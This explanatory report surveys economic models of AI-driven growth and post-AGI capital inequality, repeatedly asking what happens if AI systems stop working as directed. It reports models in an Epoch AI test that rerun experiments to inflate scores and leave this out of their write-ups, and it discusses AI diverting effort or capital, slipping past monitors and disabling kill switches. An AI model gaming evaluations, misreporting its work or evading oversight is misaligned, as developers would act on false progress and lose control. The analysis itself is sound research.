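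The planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to the Stargate data center project. Most of the spending comes years before AI produces much. The planner accepts the wait because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would be worth a comparable amount each year.

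Potlogea and Ho considered 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and they tested three optional additions that make the model's predictions more conservative. One lowers the return on research, to represent companies that cannot capture all its benefits. Another makes the planner unsure whether AI will ever automate more than 30% of tasks. The third prevents displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three additions, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

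Changing the technical parameters mostly changes when growth surges. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the most influential ones are the computing power needed for AGI, the FLOP gap and the returns to research. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, Benzell and Fradkin changed some of these on the model's website. A smaller FLOP gap delayed the surge in growth from 2027 to 2028. With the highest AGI requirement the website accepts, 10^41 FLOP, growth still reached 10% in 2030. They objected that the model is a poor tool for comparing futures because it can hardly produce one without a takeoff.

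All these dates assume that the world began spending a quarter of its output on AI in 2025. It did not, so ordinary growth in 2027 would be weak evidence against the rest of the model. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts whose general pattern is more useful than their numbers, and warns that they are probably poor near and after full automation. For instance, training in the model stops at full automation because no tasks are left to automate.

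Of these results, the enormous early investment depends most on human control. The planner gives up consumption now for a payoff that arrives when AI can do nearly everything, and that payoff reaches people only if they still direct the AI then. The model's uncertainty option gives a rough idea of how much doubt about the payoff affects investment. Lower returns to research alone barely changed investment in 2025, but adding a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks cut it from 24% of world output to about 15%. A planner who gave even odds to losing control of advanced AI might cut investment further, because people could then lose what they already had as well as the expected gain.

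Potlogea and Ho list several reasons why real investors spend so much less than the planner, including future regulation, punitive taxes on AI profits, the difficulty of building robots, and herd behavior. They don't list loss of control, but they say that the case for more investment has to be weighed against the harms of AI development, which the model leaves out.

### What reviewers objected to

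Economists mostly found the model too aggressive. Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of more than 20% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand, because they saw no time to build the robots needed to automate physical work. They doubted that a single number could describe how easily every task substitutes for every other, from trimming hedges to driving a bus. They also thought the model handled saving badly, because different people decide how much to save as income moves from workers to owners of capital, and one representative household cannot capture that change.

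Greenblatt had the opposite complaint, that the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than the takeoff he considered most likely. In his view, its assumptions about research and chip production amounted to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people. Potlogea and Ho partly agree, conceding that AI improving itself can produce a burst of software progress in the model only if the whole economy grows at absurd rates, such as 1,000% a year.

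The economists' doubts are strongest for the first few years, when factories and robots take time to build, and Greenblatt's are strongest for the period when AI outperforms people, so the objections don't cancel out. Greenblatt's objection also bears on whether a planner could control AI labor. A digital worker in *GATE* is equivalent to exactly one human worker at its task, and it is easier to imagine a planner directing a larger human-level workforce than directing systems that outthink everybody.

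The economist who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI came closest to addressing the control premise, by objecting to the idea that digital workers accumulate. The reviewer argued that algorithms and chips accumulate, while the workers are temporary copies of a program that people switch on and off as needed. This is better economics, but it makes the control premise more explicit, because it assumes that people can always switch the workers off.

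The same review notes that AI research may have harmful side effects, such as political instability and loss of control of weapons and biological hazards. Companies ignore these harms just as they ignore the benefits to others, so it is unclear whether they do too little research or too much. *GATE*'s option for side effects covers only the benefits. The review calls studying such distortions the easiest next step for other researchers. Adding these harms to the model would make the planner slow down, but AI systems would still do everything the planner assigned.

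### A constant loss in an AK economy

Diversion has a much larger long-run effect when growth comes from accumulating machines. The numbers from here on are illustrative and don't come from the sources. In an AK economy where the saving rate times A is 30% and depreciation is 5%, growth is 25% a year. If AI systems divert 20% of output to uses that produce nothing, the 30% falls to 24% and growth falls to 19%.

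An economy that depends on human labor reacts differently. In the small economy where people do all the work, 100 workers and 800 units of capital produce 200 units of output. If 20% of output disappears every year, people have 160 units left at first. They also save less, so capital shrinks until savings just replace what wears out. The economy settles at 572 units of capital and 143 units of usable output. Usable output is permanently 28% lower, but the long-run growth rate is still zero, or 2% if technology improves by 2% a year.

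The table shows usable output after the diversion begins, as a percentage of what it would have been without any.

| Years since diversion began | AK economy | Economy limited by human labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 49% | 78% |
| 20 | 30% | 76% |
| 30 | 18% | 75% |
| Long run | Approaches zero | 72% |

The difference comes from diminishing returns. When labor is scarce, the machines lost are the least useful ones, so output falls only a little. In an AK economy, all machines are equally productive, and each lost machine would have helped build more machines.

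*GATE* lies between the two cases. If AI systems divert 20% of computing power but cannot divert buildings or other equipment, output falls by about 13%, because effective labor enters production with an exponent of 0.65. With the same saving and depreciation rates as above, growth falls to about 21%. If computing power reached the limit set by waste heat and software also reached its ceiling, the number of digital workers would be fixed, as the number of people is today. A constant loss would then again lower only the level of output, not its growth rate.

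### When AI reinvests what it diverts

AI systems might use the diverted output to build machines that they control, whereas so far it has been treated as lost. Suppose the AI systems take 20% of what people's machines produce and save the same fraction of their income as people do. Total saving is the same as before the diversion began, so the whole economy still grows 25% a year, but the capital that people hold grows only 19% a year.

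A constant rate of diversion thus raises the AI-held share, ζ, over time. If AI systems start with nothing, ζ is 39% after ten years, 63% after twenty and 77% after thirty. People have as much output as they would if the diverted part were wasted. Statistics on total output would show no slowdown, so an official who watched only those would have no reason for alarm.

AI systems could also save more than people do. If a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year and people save 60% of their income, growth is 30% a year, as before. AI systems that reinvested all their income would increase their own capital by at least 45% a year. Total growth would approach that rate as their share rose, so diversion would speed up the economy in this case.

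People are not necessarily badly off in any of these cases. Their consumption grows 19% a year, doubling every four years, and their capital would stop growing only if AI systems took 83% of what it produced. But the calculation assumes that the diverted fraction stays at 20% for decades and that AI systems never compete with people for land, energy or minerals, even after the systems hold three quarters of the capital.

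## Davidson and co-authors: growth when AI does AI research

In *GATE*, a planner buys research with money. Once AI systems do the research themselves, better AI produces more research, which improves AI further, so progress can speed up even on a constant budget. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1966 that this would end in an "intelligence explosion". Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out how much of the economy's work AI must take over before feedback loops like this one make growth explosive. They call growth explosive when the growth rate itself keeps rising, which is a different test from growth reaching 30% a year. An economy just past their threshold may take many decades before its growth becomes very fast.

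### The software loop

The simplest loop involves only software. Let A be the quality of AI software, g_A its growth rate and E the research effort that goes into improving it:

g_A = θ × A^(−φ) × E^λ

As in *GATE*, φ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and θ is a constant. Now let AI do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as good gets twice as much research out of those chips, so E is proportional to A, and (with the constants folded into θ) the equation becomes

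g_A = θ × A^(λ−φ)

The ratio λ/φ is the number of times software quality eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. If it is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If it is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, and progress slows.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines "self-sustaining acceleration" as progress that speeds up without growth in human labor or computing power from outside, and an "intelligence explosion" as capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. In the equation above, any ratio over 1 produces both. Real software can't become infinitely good, so the equation must stop applying before capabilities reach infinity.

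On current evidence, the ratio is about as likely to be above 1 as below it. *GATE* uses 1.25 for software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, an earlier piece that drew on Halperin and Houlden's mathematics, gives a probability of about 50% that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. It gives about 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip technology, and about 80% for one in which AI helps produce more chips.

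Better software may not simply lead to more research, because researchers also need chips to run experiments and data to train models on. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that a shortage of either may slow software progress. For example, extra AI researchers add little if they all have to wait for the same chips.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) raises the other objection, which is about quality. It separates AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, the research it gets out of each unit of computing power on those tasks. The usual model merges them, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper reasonably calls this implausible. Software improvements that only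 let a mediocre AI researcher run on less computing power may never lead to self-sustaining AI progress.

### Software, chips and the wider economy

Davidson and colleagues join the separate loops into an innovation network, in which research and automation in one field make research in other fields more productive. In what they call the technological feedback loop, better software and better chips each increase the supply of AI labor, which can then improve software and chips. There is also an economic feedback loop, in which AI labor produces more output and the extra output pays for more chips and research.

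In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, they explain that their condition needs only three kinds of information: today's labor share, how quickly returns diminish in each field of research, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. A simplified reconstruction with rounded values shows how these combine.

Suppose AI does a fraction f of the tasks in every sector, and the number of people is constant. Effective compute grows by the sum of three growth rates: software quality, hardware quality and spending on chips. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one, so 1% more effective compute acts like f% more labor everywhere. Let r stand for the ratio λ/φ in each field of research. Then 1% more effective compute eventually adds

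- f × r_software % to software quality
- f × r_hardware % to hardware quality
- f × (1 + r_general / s) % to output, and so to spending on chips.

In the last line, the 1 is the direct effect of more labor. The other term is the effect of better technology in the rest of the economy, divided by the labor share s because a richer economy also builds more ordinary capital. If these additions come to more than the original 1%, each round of growth is larger than the one before. Growth is therefore explosive when

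f × (r_software + r_hardware + 1 + r_general / s) > 1

With values of 1 for software, 5 for hardware, one third for general technology and 60% for the labor share, the bracketed expression equals about 7.6, and growth explodes once f exceeds 13%.

Davidson and colleagues also report that threshold. They find that automating about 8% of tasks would double the economy's steady growth rate, so most of the effect comes suddenly, near the threshold. They find that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, or five times as much in the simplified condition.

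Hardware matters this much because chips have improved very quickly relative to the research that went into them. The simplified threshold of 13% depends heavily on that history. It would be about 20% if the returns to hardware research were half as high as in the past, and about 39% if hardware research stayed entirely human.

Growth can become explosive even if sectors automate at different rates. In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years. In the simplified condition, software research contributes 1, which is exactly the threshold, and everything else adds 0.33, for a total of 1.33.

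An elasticity of one is a generous assumption, because it means that tasks only people can do never hold back the rest. Korinek and Suh, like *GATE*, set it lower. With a lower elasticity, each additional unit of AI labor adds less than the last and the growth from AI tapers off, which Davidson and colleagues call endogenous dampening. They think such bottlenecks are important, but they also show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The six-year figure leaves bottlenecks out, so it isn't a forecast.

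### What diversion does to the loop

The condition has no term for AI effort spent on anything but the assigned task. It therefore assumes that all the AI labor in software research improves software as requested, and that the AI hands over what it finds. The economic loop also requires the rest of the control premise, because owners have to receive the extra output before they can spend it on chips.

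An example with invented numbers for the software loop shows how much this matters. Suppose λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.5, so λ/φ is 1.2, and software quality initially grows at 100% a year. With continuous compounding, it grows by a factor of 2.7 a year, close to the threefold annual improvement since 2012 implied by an estimate that Davidson and colleagues cite.

If AI systems always divert half their research effort, E is half as large at every level of A. Growth starts at 66% instead of 100%, but the exponent λ − φ is unchanged, so growth still accelerates. The diversion only postpones the explosion from year 10 to year 15, because better software eventually makes up for the lost effort. In the AK economy, by contrast, a constant loss lowered growth permanently.

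Diversion that rises as AI improves is another matter. Suppose the useful fraction of effort falls in proportion to A^(−η). (This η, eta, has nothing to do with the household preference in Korinek and Suh's model.) Useful effort then grows only as fast as A^(1−η), and the condition for acceleration becomes

λ(1 − η)/φ > 1

With η at 0.2, the left side is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the acceleration disappears. The table gives the growth rate of software quality at each date.

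| | Start | Year 5 | Year 8 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversion | 100% | 200% | 500% | Infinite |
| Half of effort always diverted | 66% | 98% | 140% | 194% |
| Diversion rises with A, η = 0.2 | 100% | 91% | 86% | 83% |

In the bottom row, software quality still improves about 9,000-fold in ten years, but by then AI systems spend 84% of their research effort on something else. With an η of 0.2, every tenfold improvement in software cuts the useful fraction by 37%, so control weakens substantially while growth still looks healthy. For the first few years, an outside observer would struggle to tell this economy from one with steady progress and full control.

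η could also be negative, if better AI made AI easier to direct and check. That would help the loop only for a while, since the useful fraction can't rise above 100%, whereas it can fall for as long as AI keeps improving.

Explosive growth is harder to prevent in the wider network. If the useful fraction of effective compute falls in the same way in every sector, the left side of the simplified condition shrinks by the factor 1 − η. With η at 0.2, the threshold for automation rises from 13% to about 17%. If all of software research and 5% of everything else are automated, the left side falls from 1.33 to 1.06, which is still explosive, and it drops below 1 only when η passes about 0.25. If AI did every task in the economy, η would have to exceed 0.87 to prevent explosive growth. At that value, after a thousandfold increase in effective compute, less than 1% of it would be doing what people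 had asked, but the equations would still produce explosive growth.

The growth result depends on control mainly when automation is narrow. A small loss of control could stop a software-only explosion if returns are barely above 1. When automation extends to chips, research and production, growth still explodes under nearly any loss of control that the equations can represent, though they don't model whether people would survive.

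These calculations treat diverted effort as wasted. AI systems could instead use it to improve themselves in ways nobody requested, or to improve successors that share their aims. Measured capability would then accelerate as predicted, but people would no longer control the direction of progress.

### How much AI research AI does in late 2026

OpenAI delegates some of its own research to agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step jobs). It estimates that in October 2026 they completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so part of the improvement may come from better delegation.

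Estimated success rates on individual tasks vary widely around the average. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Even so, agents do an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of work per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before, according to The Rundown AI. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

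Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so a 46% success rate on delegated tasks doesn't mean that f is 46%. Anthropic's figures come closer. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, weighted by human working time, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude worked with full autonomy on none of the measured tasks. Claude supplied many of the ratings behind these figures.

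The 13% threshold applies to tasks across the whole economy, including chip design and ordinary production, and it counts only work that AI does in place of people. This 26% therefore doesn't show that the explosion has begun. Even if all 26% counted as automated, and AI also did 5% of the work everywhere else, the value in the simplified condition would be about 0.6. It would pass 1 when AI did about two thirds of software research.

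Progress does seem to have sped up. The evaluation organization METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores on clearly defined work were rising 1.9 times as fast as in the past (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explains most of the increase. The estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

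A speed-up of this size is compatible with λ/φ above or below 1. AI assistance could raise the pace of research once, after which ideas would keep getting harder to find as before. The world's stock of AI computing power has also doubled every seven months since 2022, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Davidson and colleagues. Self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without that growth.

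### Failures of ability and failures of control

The useful fraction of AI research can be low because AI can't do the work or because it does something else. Epoch AI found both problems in a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU (AI chip) time each and asked them to invent a training technique. It compared their results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen, in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had no internet access and had to manage the entire project, from the first idea to the final analysis.

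Neither model came close to matching the human technique. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gains, but this fell to 15% after Epoch AI corrected for how much the method slowed training. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper still did not fully solve the task, which suggests that they have difficulty implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

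This is a failure of ability, and it fits the complaint about first-year students, since thousands of dollars' worth of experiments did not produce one good idea. In the growth equations, it lowers f, because developers can see that the method doesn't work and leave that part of research to people. Epoch AI notes that recent models score far better on this kind of work than models from a year earlier would have, so the limit may not last.

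Both models also inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments until random variation made a useless method look better. The transcripts show that both recognized this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye don't settle how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior.

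Whatever the explanation, this behavior is a small breach of the premise that AI labor is fully controlled. The models used part of their computing budget to look successful instead of making the improvement Epoch AI had asked for. If a developer believed the write-ups, it would build a worthless technique into its next model and record progress that had not happened. More capable models won't necessarily do this less, and they may hide it better. Epoch AI found the reruns because people reviewed the submissions closely.

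If people must review what AI researchers report, that review is a task AI has not taken over, which makes the growth condition harder to meet. In a software loop with λ/φ of 1.2 and an elasticity of one, AI must do more than 83% of the research for progress to accelerate. If checking and other human work make up a fifth of the research, progress does not accelerate, even if AI can do everything else. Honest mistakes also make checking necessary. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 after a sign error undermined an argument, and revised fourteen others the same day.

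AI developers already leave much of the checking to software. In August 2026, Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, or one in roughly 47,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week after the fact, and IT之家 reports that around 50 of them go to a human reviewer. The 0.002% is not an estimate of d, the diverted fraction, because the monitor looks for dangerous actions. Rerunning an experiment to get a better score is not obviously dangerous, so the monitor might well let it through.

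Knowing the level of diversion in one month would in any case help little in predicting whether AI progress will accelerate, since a constant d leaves the condition unchanged. Whether it accelerates depends on η. Estimating η would require running tests like Epoch AI's on successive generations of models and, each time, counting the effort that failed separately from the effort that went elsewhere.

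## Trammell and Patel: inequality when capital replaces labor

Korinek and Suh's economy has one household and *GATE* has one planner, so neither model can show which people get rich. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, address that question in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay they published in December 2025. Trammell amended it in January 2026 after economists had replied. The essay contains no formal model and gives no date for AGI. They conclude that if capital can fully replace labor, nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever is richest at the transition, or to their heirs, unless governments jointly tax capital heavily.

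### Hammers and hands

The title refers to Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past. A worker has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and the people who swing them earn more. This has kept capital's share of income in rich countries between about 20% and 40%.

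A standard formula, which the essay doesn't use, shows what would change. With a single elasticity of substitution σ between capital and labor,

capital income / labor income = c × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

where K/L is capital per worker and c is a constant. As an illustration, suppose capital earns a third of all income and capital per worker then grows tenfold. If σ is 0.5, capital's share falls to about 5%. If σ is 2, it rises to 61%. If machines and people are interchangeable, it rises to 83% and keeps climbing toward 100%.

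Most evidence puts σ below one today. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the United States. They also argue that if capital could already do without labor, each technological advance could have raised the growth rate permanently, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries. As evidence for the opposite view, Piketty cited mid-20th-century Britain and France, which had less capital and saw capital's share of income dip. Heavy regulation of capital at the time could also explain the dip.

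Once robots can do all the work, they stay useful however many there are, and the share of income going to their owners rises toward 100%. Restrepo derives the same limit formally, and it also follows from Korinek and Suh's task-based model once labor stops being scarce. Trammell clarified in January that wages need not fall. "Full automation" in the essay means that production could continue without people, though they might still work and even earn a lot.

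Trammell is less sure of the limit than the essay suggests. In an interview that Patel recorded with him and the economist Alex Imas in June 2026, Trammell said people might eventually have enough machine-made goods and spend the rest of their money on services they want from a human. He compared this to a Mongolian in the distant past predicting that he would one day have enough horses, yogurt and yurts and spend everything else on singers. That prediction would have been wrong, because machines brought new things to buy. Trammell expects the same to happen again, but said either outcome is possible.

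### Who owns the capital now

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel use it to compare today's distribution of income with the distribution of the assets that would generate income after AGI.

| | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Highest income inequality on record for any country (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 |
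| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US ownership of public stocks | 0.9 or more |
| Income after full automation, if everyone then saved and earned at the same rates | 0.95, as an example |

If all wealth became equally productive, income inequality in the United States would rise to about the present inequality of wealth, 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect it to rise further, because the kinds of capital that poorer people own would be less productive. About half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is real estate, usually part or all of a home, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots or computers. Company shares do contribute, but the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded stock held by households, the next 9% own 39%, and the bottom half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all or are in debt.

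### How the gap widens

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an earlier version of this argument, in which inequality stays at its current level. If everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, they all earn the same return, and today's fortunes grow at the same pace. Trammell and Patel think the gap would keep widening, because the rich would probably keep saving more and earning higher returns.

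An example with invented rates shows how strongly saving can affect inequality. Suppose capital earns 30% a year after depreciation, the richest 1% save 80% of that income and everyone else saves half. If the richest 1% start with 54% of the capital, they own 71% after ten years, 84% after twenty and 92% after thirty. In an economy that needs workers, all this saving would push wages up and returns down, but that doesn't happen when capital replaces labor.

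Returns may differ because the fastest-growing firms are often private, and only founders, early employees and large investors can buy in. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel link the rise to the growing importance of technology that outsiders can't easily value. But by June, Trammell seemed fairly relaxed about this. He told Patel that buying a share of the whole market was already not that hard, that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long, and that AI might cut the cost of doing so.

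Poor people and poor countries would also lose work as their usual way of catching up. Countries' incomes would stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with. A family that spent its fortune could rarely earn it back, so parents would have good reason to put money in trusts that their descendants can't quickly spend. In the long run, wealth would go to those who start out richest, save the most, take enough investment risk to grow fast without going bust, and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep saving and investing this way.

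### Taxing capital everywhere at once

Trammell and Patel mainly propose Piketty's remedy, a steeply progressive tax on capital. They acknowledge that it would do more economic harm than it does today, because in an AK economy less saving slows growth as well as lowering output. With the figures used earlier (a saving rate times A of 30%, and depreciation of 5%), a tax that made people save a tenth less would permanently cut annual growth from 25% to 22%.

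A flat consumption tax, with the revenue returned equally to everyone, would avoid this cost, a point Trammell added in January "for the economists". The tax would also let ownership concentrate completely. He and Patel want to spread the capital itself because they think ownership brings power, and they see little other reason to keep private property once machines do all the work. If only income mattered, the state might as well own everything and share out the proceeds.

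Trammell and Patel especially favor taxing large inheritances because people seem to care less about money for their heirs than about their own future spending, so an inheritance tax should reduce saving by less than a tax on that spending would. Natural resources can't move abroad or shrink when governments tax them, but they earn only about 5% of world income, which is the most a tax on them could raise. Other options include helping small investors pool their money, making it easier for firms to go public, and requiring the rich to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth.

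The main obstacle to taxing capital is capital flight. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. At an interest rate of 5%, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital in about a decade. At 100%, it takes a year. Robot factories also need no local workforce, and might operate in international waters or in space. Tax havens today stay small because their populations are small, but a haven full of robots could outgrow the rest of the world combined and then threaten anyone who tried to sanction it. Trammell and Patel therefore want the tax to be global, and they hope, without much confidence, that AI will make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce.

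### Ways to spread the capital

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, set aside how governments raise the revenue and sort the main proposals for distributing it by how much control over capital they give to citizens.

| | Who owns the capital | What control citizens have | What their income depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | None | Owners keep giving because other owners expect it |
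| Universal basic income | Private owners | They elect the politicians who tax and regulate firms | The state keeps paying |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | They elect the government that votes the shares | The state passes on the dividends |
| Universal basic capital | Citizens | They vote as shareholders | Firms pay dividends |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Citizens, who own actual equipment | They can quickly direct it, shut it down or even destroy it | Producers need equipment that citizens can switch off |

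If a firm moves abroad, a sovereign wealth fund or an individual shareholder can still collect dividends, but a government that only taxes the firm may lose the revenue. Under universal basic services, the state provides housing, food and other necessities directly instead of paying people a basic income, but ownership of the machines is the same under both policies.

Trammell and Ho discuss the worry that a basic income would not last once the state no longer needs people's work. They don't fully accept it, since rich countries already support many people whose labor has little market value, especially the elderly. But they see why people might want a stronger guarantee. Their extreme example is the kill switch, which would let people withhold their capital the way striking workers withhold their labor. They acknowledge, however, that building destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure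 could be immensely dangerous.

People could also buy shares with their basic income, so it isn't obvious that the state should hand out shares instead of cash. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons: people might save too little, widespread ownership might protect everybody from a few owners with private drone armies, and the state might invest more cheaply than millions of small savers. In the interview with Patel, Imas raised the practical problem that nobody knows which firms' shares to hand out. Trammell proposed that the government buy the shares with revenue from a broad tax, instead of expropriating whichever company is famous.

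Only the kill switch addresses the possibility that AI labor stops following orders. The other schemes assume that AI systems will carry out a shareholder's vote or a regulator's order. But Trammell and Ho present the switch as protection against other people. The switch would protect against AI systems only if they could neither disable it nor copy themselves to hardware without one.

### Which claims need controlled AI

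Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complains that Trammell and Patel's essay mixes many arguments. Albrecht separates out two claims, that labor's share of income goes to zero and that a global capital tax is then essentially the only way to limit inequality. These claims depend on control of AI labor in very different ways.

As in Korinek and Suh's model, the fall in the labor share doesn't depend on AI being obedient, and loss of control could even strengthen the result. The scenario in which people spend most of their money on human singers and therapists depends on demand for those services. Patel suggested in June that a few owners, human or AI, who only want to accumulate would be enough to undermine that scenario, and that evolution would favor them even without catastrophic misalignment. Trammell agreed that people who never tire of capital would save the most and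 end up with most of the wealth, and capital's share of income would then approach 100%. AI systems that wanted only more computing power would have the same effect.

Official statistics might not show it, though. The two discussed a self-replicating space probe that legally owns itself and spends its resources on making more probes. Whether this counts toward GDP depends on accounting conventions, and Trammell thought that the labor share, as economists usually count it, could still be high in a world with such probes. A high measured labor share would then be weak evidence of how much of the world people controlled.

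The claim that today's rich will inherit the future needs many more assumptions. In the reply *Dos Capital*, Zvi, a blogger who writes about AI, lists what the essay assumes, including that people survive and remain the main owners of capital, that they can invest sensibly among minds far better than theirs, and that private property stays secure at any scale. The tax proposals also assume a working human government whose taxes people pay. Zvi accepts that the conclusions follow from these assumptions but finds the resulting world absurd.

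The essay's description of who will end up with most of the wealth fits AI systems well. AI systems could be more patient than any family, take exactly the right risks and commit to a plan for centuries. Trammell and Patel mention that AI may be better than people at commitment, and they expect charitable trusts to gain wealth for similar reasons, but they don't consider AI systems as owners.

Suppose the illustration with the richest 1% also includes AI systems that begin with 1% of the capital, taken from everyone else's share, and save all their income. They hold only about 7% after thirty years, but about two thirds after a century, when the richest 1% of people hold almost all the rest. This happens without any AI system stealing or neglecting its work. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka include this kind of AI ownership in a formal model.

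In a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit predicts a more complete shift, with the human share of capital falling to roughly zero. He argues that fast technological change keeps creating new kinds of capital, and that AI systems will be better than people at choosing which kinds to buy. If AI systems also spend wealth on their own goals, he would count that as consumption, which economists have so far measured only for people.

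### Property, taxes and force

Kulveit's deeper objection is that assuming secure property rights means assuming something about who holds power. A claim to a share or a house is often just an entry in a database, and it has force because a state is able and willing to back it. Zvi adds that it is odd for the post to assume property is sacred while calling for heavy taxes on wealth.

Power over taxation can matter more than ownership. In the small economy with 5,800 units of capital, output was 2,000 and AI systems held 95% of the capital, which left people with an income of 163, down from 200 before AI. If a government taxes all capital income at 10% and distributes the revenue to people, the AI systems pay 184 and human income rises to 347. If the government can tax only human owners, the tax moves money between people and their total income stays at 163. So people could lose most of the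 capital and still have more income than before AI, provided their government could tax AI systems and wanted to.

The two sides disagree about whether it could. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to get politically easier if democracy lasts. The state would no longer need to let people keep their earnings as an incentive to work hard, and voters tend to regard inherited capital income as less deserved than wages. They accept that workers gained political power partly because production needed them. But they think people can also gain power from being able to destroy things, and that societies could find a way to keep some of this power widely distributed. Their example is a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay, though they hope for a form of this power that wouldn't endanger the world.

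This is the weakest part of the essay. As Kulveit points out, biological weapons endanger people far more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a reason to reduce or confine its human population. He also argues that states depend on people because people staff the offices and the army, vote, and can revolt. AI would weaken all these forms of dependence at about the same time as it replaced workers. An earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, makes the related argument that AI that replaces labor gives society less reason to care about people and makes existing powers harder to dislodge.

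Some people expect AI systems to protect human property out of self-interest. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), Assadi argues that they would do so even if humans were pure rentiers, who live off their capital and do no work that AI systems want. Seizing human property might disrupt the capital markets that AI systems use. Zvi doubts this argument, since rulers have often seized the wealth of rich groups with little power while respecting everyone else's. Assadi's argument works best if AI systems can't take human property without making their own seem less safe, but the line between humans and AI looks easy to draw.

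An owner could also lose control while keeping full legal ownership. Kulveit compares people among much more capable AI systems to five-year-olds, whose parents can change the children's wishes, often just by explaining the consequences. Economic models usually take preferences as given. If AI advisers had shaped shareholders' preferences, the shareholders might still hold secure title, receive every dividend and have a working off switch, but never want to use it.

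### Forecast or conditional model

Kulveit has "close to zero trust in the conclusions when read as futurism". His complaint, which he extends to most economic writing on AGI, is that authors work out a narrow model with convenient assumptions, and then they or their readers treat the result as a forecast. If a model ignores ten considerations that could each reverse its conclusion, and the usual view on each has a 60% chance of being right, the conclusion has only a 0.6% chance of holding. He gives Trammell and Patel's central assumptions about a 1% chance of holding.

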